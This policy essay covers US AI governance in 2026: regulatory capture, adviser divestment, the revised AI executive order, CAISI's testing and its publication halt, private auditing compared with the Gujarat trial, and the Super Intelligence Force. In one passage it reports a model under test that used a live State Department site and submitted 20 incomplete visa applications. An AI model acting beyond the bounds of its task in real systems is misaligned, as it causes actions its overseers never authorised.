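An expert who sold $5 million in shares that cost almost nothing would owe about $1.2 million in federal tax, at a combined rate of 23.8 per cent. A permanent official can postpone paying this tax, but a special government employee can't. The rule therefore discourages part-time advisers the most from selling, although they are the most likely to have other interests.

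That is a reason to change the tax rule rather than give up on divestment. Congress could offer the same certificate to any special government employee who sells every holding in the industry. The government could also let new testers keep shares they can't legally sell, provided they stay out of cases involving that company and the government publishes the name of whoever replaces them on those cases.

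Nobody appears to have counted how many AI experts refuse public jobs because of these rules, so the size of the loss is unknown. Sacks's case is weak evidence either way. He sold substantial holdings and took the job, but he had waivers for those he kept and might have declined without them. In the banking study described earlier, states whose examiners more often found jobs in finance were stricter supervisors, which is some reason to let people keep moving between industry and government.

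Advice also needs less protection from conflicts of interest than decisions do. An investor can explain in a public meeting why a testing period is too long, and officials without a stake can then judge the argument. The science council partly works like this, because US law requires advisory committees to balance points of view and meet mostly in public. But these duties apply to the committee's work, so they do not cover a private call from one of its members.

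Anyone who tests models, signs orders or drafts the rules should have to divest fully. Experts who want to keep their investments can still advise, as long as they do so openly.

### A test for capture

An adviser with investments may give good advice, and an industry may be right that a rule is harmful. Carpenter and Moss (2013) object to blaming capture whenever regulation disappoints. Their definition, given at the start, can serve as a three-part test.

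To show capture, a critic has to state the public interest clearly enough for someone else to dispute it, and then show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry. The hardest part is showing that the industry caused the move. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, note that generations of research have mostly found correlations between decisions and industry interests.

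Trump's AI order is a good case for the test because both versions are public. On 21 May 2026, the White House called off the signing ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already on their way to Washington. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. He signed a revised version twelve days later.

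### The two versions of the order

Apart from wording and numbering, the final order in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* differs from the draft in Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* in only two ways. The draft let developers give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and the signed order cut the limit to 30 days. The signed order also added the Commerce Secretary to the officials consulted, where the draft had listed only the head of NIST.

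The signed order kept the draft's role for the NSA director and its clause against mandatory licensing. Sacks had opposed the draft, but according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), he praised the signed order for forbidding a licensing system.

People who followed the order disagree about how much the shorter review period matters. Sacks argued in a post quoted in MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026) that developers could now take part without delaying their releases. Sean Cooksey, a former lawyer to Vice President Vance who now works for a lobbying firm, thinks Sacks won a battle but "lost the war". In BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), he calls the result a minor win for the industry because the government still sets the standards and might make the system mandatory later.

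### Did policy move away from the public interest?

Carpenter suggests using statutes to identify the public interest, ProMarket reports, but no statute covers the testing of frontier models. The order names two aims, innovation and security, which conflict here. Polls don't settle where the public interest lies either. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, found that 79 per cent of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release, but that finding is little help in deciding whether testing should take 30 days or 90.

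A workable test is whether officials have enough time to find serious flaws and get them fixed before attackers can use the model. By that test, cancelling the order altogether would have been a clear loss, since the voluntary system would not have existed. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) adds that cancellation would not have freed developers from the government, because officials would have kept demanding access case by case, without settled rules. The actual loss lasted only twelve days.

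The shorter period is harder to judge. Industry officials had asked for 14 days, so the change from 90 to 30 gave them most of the cut they wanted. It may have weakened security, but Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, accept that a 90-day wait puts a developer in a race at a real disadvantage, and that the government might not have had enough testers. They cite a recent three-month span in which companies released six models. At that rate, about six models would be under review at any time with a 90-day period, and about two with a 30-day period.

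Participation also matters, because the system is voluntary. For example, if two of six developers would accept 90 days and all six would accept 30, the total testing time is the same, but the shorter period covers every developer. There is no published estimate of how many days testers need or how many developers would have refused the longer period, so the second part of the test remains unproved for the main change in the text.

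### Did the industry cause the change?

The evidence is strongest for Sacks's intervention. *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026) relies on a senior White House official and two other people. By their account, Sacks had taken part in a review of the order that week, and officials thought he supported it. He began to raise concerns on Wednesday night and called Trump on Thursday morning without telling the staff. He argued that companies were already cooperating and that reviews would slow them down.

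Other business leaders may have helped. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, both spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Semafor adds that opponents found allies at the National Economic Council and on the vice president's staff. But Musk called the story false, and Meta also disputed it. Both said the conversations took place only after Trump had decided, according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*

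The industry was also divided. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Anthropic and OpenAI had favoured the voluntary system. He also describes a dispute between Commerce and the intelligence agencies over testing, which is one of several rival explanations for the cancellation.

| Explanation | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sacks passed on the industry's objections | Three people told Cai and colleagues about his intervention | He may have acted on his own beliefs |
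| Musk and Zuckerberg persuaded Trump | Axios and Semafor cite people familiar with the matter | Musk and Meta say the calls came afterwards |
| Trump dislikes regulation | A source told Axios so, and his own remarks fit | He had planned to sign, and later did |
| Too few chief executives could attend | Four people gave Cai and colleagues this as a partial reason | It doesn't explain the shorter period |
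| Agencies disagreed about their roles | Kahn describes the dispute, and an industry source questioned the Treasury's role | The main roles hardly changed in the signed order |

Several of these explanations could be true together. The most important unknown is what happened between the review Sacks attended and Wednesday night. Cai and colleagues report that industry officials received a summary of the order on Tuesday, and the timing fits two accounts. If companies then asked Sacks to stop the order, their request was part of the cause. If he changed his mind on his own, this was a disagreement, or at most the shared outlook that Kwak describes.

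Industry pressure also helped revive the order. According to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, executives at several of the largest AI companies told the administration it could not put off a framework forever. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the National Cyber Director worked to bring the order back. Sacks joined the decisive meeting on 1 June by phone, and Trump approved the text that night because he felt enough of the industry accepted 30 days.

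The evidence of industry influence is therefore stronger for the shorter period than for the cancellation. Companies asked for a shorter period, the signed text gave them one, and their consent reportedly mattered to the president. But nobody has shown that this change harmed the public. The cancellation more clearly harmed the public, but its cause is still disputed. Neither event has strong evidence for all three parts of the test.

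A single order could not meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, which requires policy to turn towards the industry consistently or repeatedly. The chip cases add some support for capture, because Nvidia's chief executive also had direct access to the president before favourable decisions. The June letter against Anthropic is evidence against it, although a competitor's interests may have influenced the letter if Amazon did raise the alarm.

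### Recording the calls

It is unclear whether section 208 covered Sacks's call. He no longer held his White House post, but members of the science council are normally special government employees when they do its work. The review he attended that week looks more like government work than a private conversation does. Even if the section applied, prosecutors would have to show that the order directly and predictably affected something he owned. He had sold his shares in Meta and xAI. Craft's other investments include Replit, which makes AI coding tools, according to the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration*. Delaying new models might have slowed improvements to Replit's tools, but it could have slowed rival products just as much.

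The public can't request the presidential records that could answer these questions until five years after the president leaves office, and confidential advice can stay closed for twelve years. If Trump leaves in January 2029, that advice could stay closed until 2041.

Congress could require White House staff to log any contact about a pending AI decision with someone who has a financial stake in it, whether or not that person holds a government post. The log would list the name, time, subject and stake, and the White House would send it to congressional committees within a week. Presidents would object that they need confidential advice, though leaving out what people said would partly address that. A determined president could still avoid the log by using a private phone. In May 2026, even this limited log could have shown whether Musk and Zuckerberg spoke to Trump before or after he decided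 not to sign.

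## Securing tests and information that do not depend on the firms overseen

Even an official who owns no shares in the industry and doesn't want to work there has to find out what a new model can do, and the developer knows far more about it than anyone else. This gives the developer an ordinary kind of influence that a log of calls to the White House would not reveal.

Suppose a government tester wants to know whether a model could help a novice make a nerve agent. The developer supplies a copy with the safeguards switched off, suggests prompts that bring out its full ability, and lends an engineer to explain odd results. When the model fails at one step, the engineer says the model lacks the knowledge, but the tester can't easily rule out that the test was badly set up. After a year of such work, even though nobody has lied or offered anyone a job, the tester will probably have adopted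 the developer's list of dangers and its idea of a worrying result.

### Too much information and too little

Wendy Wagner, the legal scholar whose work Kwak draws on, called one form of this problem information capture. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010) blames the way US agencies make rules. A court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored a significant comment, and a company that leaves a point out of its comments may be unable to raise it in court later. Both encourage companies to submit everything they have. Groups with few staff can't keep up and drop out, leaving the agency to deal mostly with the industry. Wagner wanted the law to give participants a reason to be brief.

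*Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), by Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters, examined 90 US air pollution standards. Industry had far more informal contact with the Environmental Protection Agency than public-interest groups did while officials were drafting the proposals, and much of the work was done before the public could comment.

An AI developer can influence officials just as well by sending them too little information. The agencies Wagner describes could at least order a factory to report its emissions, but American and British testers see only what developers agree to show them.

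In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and three co-authors asked 17 AI policy experts how the industry influences US policy. Fifteen named agenda-setting, or influencing which problems officials take up. Thirteen named advocacy, ten named the industry's influence over academic research, and nine named its management of the information that reaches policymakers. Seven named the media, and seven named the deference officials show to high-status companies. The experts worried most that capture would produce weak rules or none, the opposite of the barriers to entry Stigler had in mind.

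These counts show how often the experts mentioned a channel, not how much it changed policy. Seventeen experts are also too few to represent the field, and people who study capture may be more likely than others to see it.

### What companies put in public comments

Public comments offer stronger evidence because anyone can read them. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 13,698 comments on 40 AI-related proposed rules and requests for information issued by ten federal agencies. After removing mass-produced letters, files without readable text and comments shorter than two pages, they had 2,664 left. They then used a language model to extract every source the commenters cited and compared the results with passages they had marked by hand.

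Tran and colleagues found that a business comment of average length cited about 4 sources, while one from a university or a civil society group cited 9 or 10. This suggests that companies were not burying officials in technical material. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited over three times as many legal sources as the companies did.

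Only 16 per cent of the research that businesses cited was their own, compared with 40 per cent for universities, although the paper's discussion says that businesses most often refer to their own research. About 56 per cent of the 779 commenters in that part of the study cited their own organisation's work at least once, but 38 of them accounted for 55 per cent of all self-citations, and only 10 of the 38 were businesses. When businesses did cite their own research, 64 per cent of the citations were to papers that had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5 per cent for universities.

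Tran and colleagues conclude that the industry probably does not capture regulators through the information in public comments alone. Their conclusion is reasonable, but the study measures something narrower than Wagner's idea. It adjusts for the length of each comment, so it doesn't show whether companies sent more material in total. It also leaves out reports attached to comments. A developer describing how its own model behaves has nothing to cite, and officials can't check the description without access to the model. The study has no data on how officials used the comments, since many of the proposals have not led to rules.

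Tran and colleagues also review research that suggests an agency's reply to a comment is a poor sign that the comment influenced the rule. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Officials often cited comments from well-resourced groups only to reject them, perhaps to protect the rule in court.

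The comment file may therefore need the least repair of any part of the process. Private meetings during drafting are harder to observe, as is the testing of unreleased models, and the industry has a greater advantage in both.

### Two institutes without a right of access

The United States and Britain have each built a public body that can examine models for itself, but the two differ greatly in size.

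| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 30 | More than three times as many |
| Yearly funding | About $15 million | Roughly $80 million to $90 million |
| Legal access to models | None; voluntary agreements | None; voluntary agreements |
| Publication | No model assessments since June 2026, according to press reports | Publishes research and some test results |

Accounts of the American budget differ. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* gives $10 million, about an eighth of the British budget. Transformer gives $15 million because it adds half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund, and it says Britain spends almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. They also imply that UK AISI has more money per employee, which it can spend on computing time and outside specialists.

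The bill that would put CAISI into law could narrow the gap only a little, because the House appropriations committee had set a $20 million ceiling, according to Transformer.

CAISI has obtained more through voluntary access than one might expect. In its deleted May announcement, CAISI stated that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards, and the agreements allowed testing in classified facilities. Experts from other agencies could participate through a task force CAISI convened.

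A developer can end such an arrangement at any time, so a tester who wants to be invited back has a reason to avoid embarrassing it. Bank supervisors face similar pressure when banks can switch to another regulator. The pressure on testers matters less as long as their findings mostly help the developer fix its product.

A legal right of access should cover both the model and the record of every step an AI agent takes. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher quoted by AP, gives the example of an agent that books a flight. A test that checks only whether the flight is booked can miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. Testers need the full record to catch such mistakes, and only the developer has it when an agent works inside the developer's own systems.

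### The halt on CAISI's reports

CAISI could examine models without relying on the developers' conclusions, but from June 2026 it could not publish its findings. The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June that officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the government carried out the order of 2 June. The report, which Hindustan Times carried as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relies on unnamed sources, who said CAISI was still testing models and working with other agencies.

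The reported reason was national security. According to Gizmodo's summary, officials were increasingly worried that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. An attacker could learn from a detailed assessment which model to use and what to ask it. But Hindustan Times reports that some officials saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more say over testing.

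The security argument doesn't cover everything CAISI used to publish. In a letter dated 26 June, Budd (2026) pointed out that CAISI had exposed serious security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anyone could download and test those models, so attackers could learn much the same without CAISI's help, but withholding such findings deprived American companies considering the models of a warning. Budd supported the NSA's role in testing, but asked that CAISI be allowed to continue its work alongside other parts of the government and to publish its research "to the extent possible".

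The halt also made the public more dependent on developers. In the dispute over Fable 5, for example, outsiders had only Anthropic's account of the weakness to rely on.

Industry pressure is a poor explanation for the halt. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI the week before the Journal's report, and its policy chief praised the unit's testing. Developers may value a civilian tester that can vouch for them but has no power to stop them. David Sacks, who was closer to the industry's sceptics of regulation, did warn that overzealous testing could slow releases, but his warning applied to any tester, not only CAISI.

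The Journal's sources said the halt would last while officials put the order into effect, but in early November AP reported that CAISI was still not publishing its research. By then the White House had become more involved in running the agency. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report from October that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with Commerce. The same report claims that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage CAISI about six months earlier. If so, Cairncross was already one of its managers when he told it to stop publishing, so his instruction looks less like outside interference.

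Some work has become public again. On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a draft about measuring how much AI helps its users ("SI", for super intelligence, is the administration's preferred term). This lets outsiders criticise CAISI's methods, though a guide to testing does not replace the test results. Information about the wider testing system is also scarce. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the National Cyber Director's office declined to give key documents to the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, despite a September agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

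A rule could require CAISI to publish within 30 days which dangers it tested for, which version of the model it used, and whether the model passed. CAISI could withhold prompts and attack code until the developer had repaired the weakness, but would send the full report to the congressional committees at once. An official who wanted to delay even the short version would have to give a signed, written reason. The rule would need an exception, with an expiry date, for results that are dangerous in themselves, such as the news that a model already on sale can design a pathogen.

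### Tests that developers haven't seen

A tester who borrows the developer's own tests learns little that the developer doesn't already know. Questions from public tests end up in the data developers use to train new models, so a high score may show only that the model was trained on the answers.

The US government has started to build its own tests. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reports that NIST will grade models on data it keeps private. In October, Scale AI, which makes tests and training data, released a chemistry test it had developed with CAISI (now CAISSI). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis. Experts wrote questions whose answers could serve harmless or harmful purposes, and Scale withheld the data so that models could not learn it.

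Scale ran the test on about 30 frontier models. They answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best model answered about 67 per cent correctly. Models usually answered a question even when they identified a possible harmful use for it. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

A hidden test of 600 questions is precise enough to check a developer's claims, because chance would usually move a score near 50 per cent by no more than 4 points either way. If a developer reported 40 per cent on comparable questions and the government measured 55, chance would not explain the gap. The developer might have tested a weaker version or failed to bring out the model's full ability.

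But the test is independent of the developers only if Scale, which made it, is also independent of them. Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49 per cent of Scale in June 2025, and other developers have been Scale's customers. CAISI chose the test's subject, and Scale's policy chief told FedScoop that the government should analyse the results and make the decisions. The government should also keep its own copy of the questions and replace some of them every year without telling Scale, so that no company with a stake in the scores has seen the whole test.

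### Private auditors as an alternative

Governments could also get information from private auditors, who can pay higher salaries than a public agency and hire faster. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a version of this in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argue that governments lack the knowledge to write good technical rules, while companies that regulate themselves don't answer to voters. Under their plan, the government would decide which outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which.

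For example, a government might require that no released model give a novice substantial help in making a nerve agent. One private regulator might rely on tests before release and another on monitoring users afterwards. The government would compare their results and withdraw the licence of any regulator that failed. The plan depends on the government being able to measure the outcome, so it still needs its own testers.

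Ball would make the arrangement voluntary. A developer that opted in would have to meet a heightened standard of care, and a private body would check that it did. In return, the law would protect the developer from liability for harm caused by people who misuse its models. The private body would oversee the whole company and not just one model, because developers now change their models almost weekly, so a rule tied to a model soon becomes outdated. It could also pass safety information between competitors, who might break competition law if they shared it directly.

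Ball thinks a central government regulator would be dangerous as well as slow to make rules. He considers it reasonable to object to any group having absolute control over something as powerful as AI. On this view, politicians as well as industry would want to capture a single regulator that can decide who may build frontier models.

The events of 2026 give this argument some support. White House officials silenced the government's main testing unit with an instruction, and a single letter from the Commerce Department took two models offline. Officials would have found it harder to silence five private auditors with separate owners. But they could still have threatened to withdraw the auditors' licences, so private auditing reduces the danger only if the law also protects auditors from the government.

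Both plans let the developer choose its overseer, so, as with company accounts, an auditor who fails a client may lose that client. Suppose, with invented figures, that an auditor expects $8 million in future fees from one developer and $20 million from others. The developer will dismiss the auditor if its model fails. The government rechecks one audit in five and takes away the licence of any auditor who has passed a dangerous model. A false pass keeps the $8 million four times out of five, which is worth $6.4 million on average. It loses the other $20 million one time in five, which costs $4 million on average. The auditor therefore earns more by lying unless the government rechecks at least about 29 per cent of audits.

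If the developer can't dismiss the auditor, the $8 million no longer depends on the verdict. The auditor then gains nothing from a false pass and still risks losing the licence, so rechecking one audit in five is a strong deterrent, unless the developer secretly pays the auditor.

### The trial in Gujarat

The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this reasoning in a real market, working with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Factories there had to have a private auditor measure their pollution every year, and they chose and paid the auditor themselves.

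The economists randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new two-year audit system. Each of these factories got a randomly chosen auditor, who was paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Technical staff repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements soon after the audits, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. The other factories carried on as before. The economists took independent measurements at both groups of factories to check whether the auditors had reported truthfully.

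Under the old system, many auditors reported false readings. They reported that 7 per cent of the factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while independent measurements put the share at 59 per cent. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The factories they audited also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment for its audit scheme in 2015.

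The results are strong evidence against letting firms choose and pay their auditors. They don't show which part of the new system mattered most, because every factory in the new group had randomly assigned auditors, central payment and rechecks together. A government that copied only the central payment might see much less improvement.

AI audits are also harder to check than smoke measurements. A second inspector can repeat a particle reading with the same instrument and compare the number with a legal limit, but two competent teams may disagree about whether a model can help make a weapon because one prompted it more effectively. If the government punished every disagreement, auditors would all copy the government's method and miss whatever that method missed. The factories also had reason to fear an honest report, since the regulator could shut them down. American officials have no comparable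 law for AI, so an accurate audit might change little.

### Who would hire the AI auditors

The table compares current proposals by who chooses the auditor, who pays, and who can end the relationship. Where a proposal doesn't specify this, the developer is assumed to hire and pay the auditor as an ordinary client would.

| Arrangement | Chooses the auditor | Pays | Can end the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
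| Gujarat, old system | Factory | Factory | Factory |
| Gujarat, trial | Chance | Central pool | Organisers of the trial |
| Hadfield and Clark | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer | Developer; government by withdrawing the licence |
| Ball | Developer, if it opts in | Developer | Developer; government by withdrawing authorisation |
| Great American AI Act draft | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer | Developer; government by withdrawing the licence |
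| White House Accord, September 2026 | Developer | Developer | Developer |

None of the AI proposals in the table resembles the arrangement that worked in Gujarat. The Great American AI Act draft would at least require frontier developers to have a licensed auditor, but Transformer notes that they would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

The accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September provides for an outside auditor. Because the accord is voluntary, it can't stop a company from choosing its own auditor. AP reports that the administration has not said how it will monitor companies. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted outside evaluation, but according to AP, their companies can limit evaluators' access and do without their evaluations.

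Two California bills, in their 2025 forms, would each have addressed part of the problem. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 would have had the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. A certified developer would have gained a defence against some lawsuits, much as in Ball's plan. That defence makes certification more valuable, so it matters more that developers don't choose their certifiers. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report misconduct. A register helps exclude dishonest auditors, but most of Gujarat's auditors were presumably ordinary professionals influenced by who paid them.

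A law based on the trial could charge every frontier developer a fixed levy and assign auditors at random from a licensed list. If six developers each paid $5 million a year, the pool would hold $30 million, twice CAISI's current funding. The Office of Thrift Supervision showed the danger of a regulator depending on fees from firms it wants to keep. Under a compulsory levy, a developer could not take its money elsewhere, so neither the auditors nor the agency running the pool would need to win its favor.

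Developers would object that a randomly chosen auditor might also work for a competitor and pass on their secrets. Before the draw, they could strike out any auditor with a recent contract at a rival, provided that at least three names remained. The small number of developers is a harder problem. If three auditors share six developers, each developer has a one-in-three chance of drawing the same auditor the next year. An auditor's employees may also still hope for a job at a developer they audit, so the waiting periods proposed for government testers should apply to them too.

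CAISI would then recheck a random sample of audits with its own hidden tests, since rerunning the auditor's tests would mostly reproduce the same mistakes. If the results differed, the auditor could explain why before losing pay or a licence, and an independent panel would settle the dispute. This would protect an auditor who had found something CAISI missed.

Some tests would have to stay entirely with the government. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Gold that only a government can adequately measure some risks, such as whether a model knows classified information and might leak it. A private auditor can't run that test without access to the classified information.

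## Coordinating the bodies that remain separate

Even if private auditors took over much of the testing, several public bodies would still deal with the same developers. Export officials, model testers, prosecutors and state governments each have reasons to stay separate. The remaining task is to stop them from contradicting each other or leaving a case for another body to handle.

### Five tools, from weakest to strongest

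In a 2012 article, Freeman and Rossi described four main ways in which US agencies work together: consultation, written agreements, joint rules and management by the White House. Later that year the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, built on their work in Recommendation 2012-5. It advised agencies with related tasks to adopt coordination policies, publish agreements with broad policy implications, and track what coordination costs. The table adds a fifth tool, the lead agency.

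| Tool | What it fixes | What it costs | How its failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | One body acts without knowing what another knows | Some staff time and a short delay | Advisers hear of a decision after it is final, or never get an answer |
| Written agreement | Nobody knows who handles which case | Weeks of negotiation, then regular updating | Staff can't find the agreement or don't follow it |
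| Joint rule | Two bodies set conflicting requirements | Months or years of drafting | Deadlines pass because one body won't agree |
| Lead agency | A firm has to answer several bodies separately | Less weight for the other bodies' concerns | The others open parallel inquiries |
| Central coordinator | Bodies of equal rank can't settle a dispute | More power for one office | Everyone waits for the coordinator, who leaves no record of reasons |

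Consultation does little if the official in charge can ignore the advice. The June 2026 order requires the NSA director to consult others before designating a model, but not to give reasons for rejecting their advice. Requiring the director to respond in writing would make the advice harder to ignore.

CAISI and the NSA have no rule for what happens when their test results differ. They could set one in a written agreement, which they could draft within weeks and without Congress. But courts rarely enforce such agreements, and new managers may drop them.

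Joint rules bind more firmly, but the time they take varies widely. In 2010 the US environmental and road safety agencies, acting under separate statutes, issued joint car standards that let manufacturers build one national fleet. Five financial agencies took more than three years to agree on the Volcker Rule, which restricts banks' trading for their own profit. AI testing methods could be out of date after that long.

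A lead agency is quicker because the others advise and one decides, much as Commerce does at the first stage of a disputed chip licence. A coordinator handles disputes that no lead agency has the standing to settle. Each step down the table gives more power to fewer people, so the sensible choice is the weakest tool that fixes the problem, though the Trump administration chose the strongest one in October 2026.

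### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, five days after the White House accord with six technology companies. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, who heads the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Pete Hegseth are members, and *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Scott Bessent. David Sacks, whose investments raised the questions described earlier, takes part from outside the government.

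The force reports to Trump and Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the charter directs the force to review AI risks and how firms now report breaches, then recommend how to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities". Hindustan Times adds that the charter raises the question of whether developers should be legally required to notify the government.

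Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that the members adopted the charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day deadline. The final report is therefore due about 12 February 2027. Counting from Trump's announcement would give 1 February.

No statute created the force, and El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* notes that Trump did not specify its authority in his founding post. Channel NewsAsia's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* describes it simply as a group of advisers. But several of the advisers run agencies that can investigate a company, cancel its contracts or freeze its assets.

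#### What the force has coordinated

Its supporters can point to quick work on incident reporting. Anthropic had disclosed that a model under test was told to fill in a practice copy of a government form and, when the copy failed to load, found the real form on a State Department website. Between May and August the model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, and the department processed none of them. At its first meeting the force put Michael in charge of designing a process for developers to report such events, a job no single official had held before, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

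Clayton argues for the task force in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He says the public wants to know that the government makes developers address any harm they cause. He also wants candid talks with the companies, so that officials stay informed without holding up development.

The force has since set dates for part of the voluntary accord. On 3 December the six companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to set up minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Channel NewsAsia's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company will also aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance by the end of January. Outsiders can check whether the companies meet these dates, which the accord as signed didn't include.

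The agencies are less well coordinated than the organisation chart suggests. The day after Michael got his assignment, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents, with their own reporting channels. Unless Michael's process replaces those channels, developers will have one more place to report to. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, found no sign of CISA in the task force, although CISA is the agency that deals with hospitals and utilities after an attack.

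The force has also sent mixed messages about punishment. In October its leaders warned that "delayed notification" and a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 12 November the force urged agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, possibly longer, according to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk, citing Bloomberg.

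It is unclear who would benefit from the liability relief. In the Bloomberg account, it should encourage AI companies to report. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes it as relief for organisations whose defences an AI-driven attack has overwhelmed. A bank's lawyer and a developer's lawyer could each conclude that their client was covered. The task force could resolve this by publishing a page of text saying who is covered.

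The two messages would be compatible if officials punished firms that stay silent and went easier on those that report promptly. American aviation works roughly like this. Pilots send reports of their own mistakes to NASA, which doesn't regulate them, and the aviation regulator normally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

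#### Less conflict or more personal authority?

Without a statute, a coordinator has to rely on powers that belong to others. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* describes an interview in which Michael vowed to use executive tools, including export controls, against developers that don't cooperate with the government. The Commerce Department controls export licensing, and the Pentagon can only make recommendations. But after the letter of June 2026, developers would be unwise to dismiss the warning.

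The FTC is harder to coordinate. By law, its commissioners vote on whether to bring a case. Shorouk reported that within days of the accord, the agency had laid the groundwork for legal action over the safety of AI products. Its chairman is also a vice chair of a group that asks regulators to hold back on cyber incidents. The force can't order the commissioners to do anything, but it reports to the president, who has been able to dismiss them since *Trump v. Slaughter*.

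Hindustan Times reports that Representative Lori Trahan sees no durable strategy in a group that Congress has not authorised, and that Representative Josh Gottheimer asks whether it will bring concrete protections or only publicity. The next president could dissolve the group in a day. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, points out that an intelligence chief now leads discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, a wide remit for someone whose main job is foreign threats.

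An informal coordinator can both reduce conflict and gain authority, because both result from everyone taking direction from one source. The force seems to be doing some of each. It has made someone responsible for the reporting problem and set some deadlines for the accord. It has also made it hard for a company to tell advice from an instruction, or to know whose decision it would challenge in court.

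A few written rules would separate the two effects. Each recommendation could name the agency that would carry it out, the statute that agency would use, and any member who disagreed. The agency would then publish its own reasons. Clayton could still settle disputes quickly, but he couldn't use another department's power without that department answering for it.

### The Justice Department's notification procedure

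The Justice Department's task force coordinates work in a smaller field. The Attorney General set it up in a memorandum dated 13 October, and the department announced it on 5 November. Two officials who report to him, Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss, lead the task force, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

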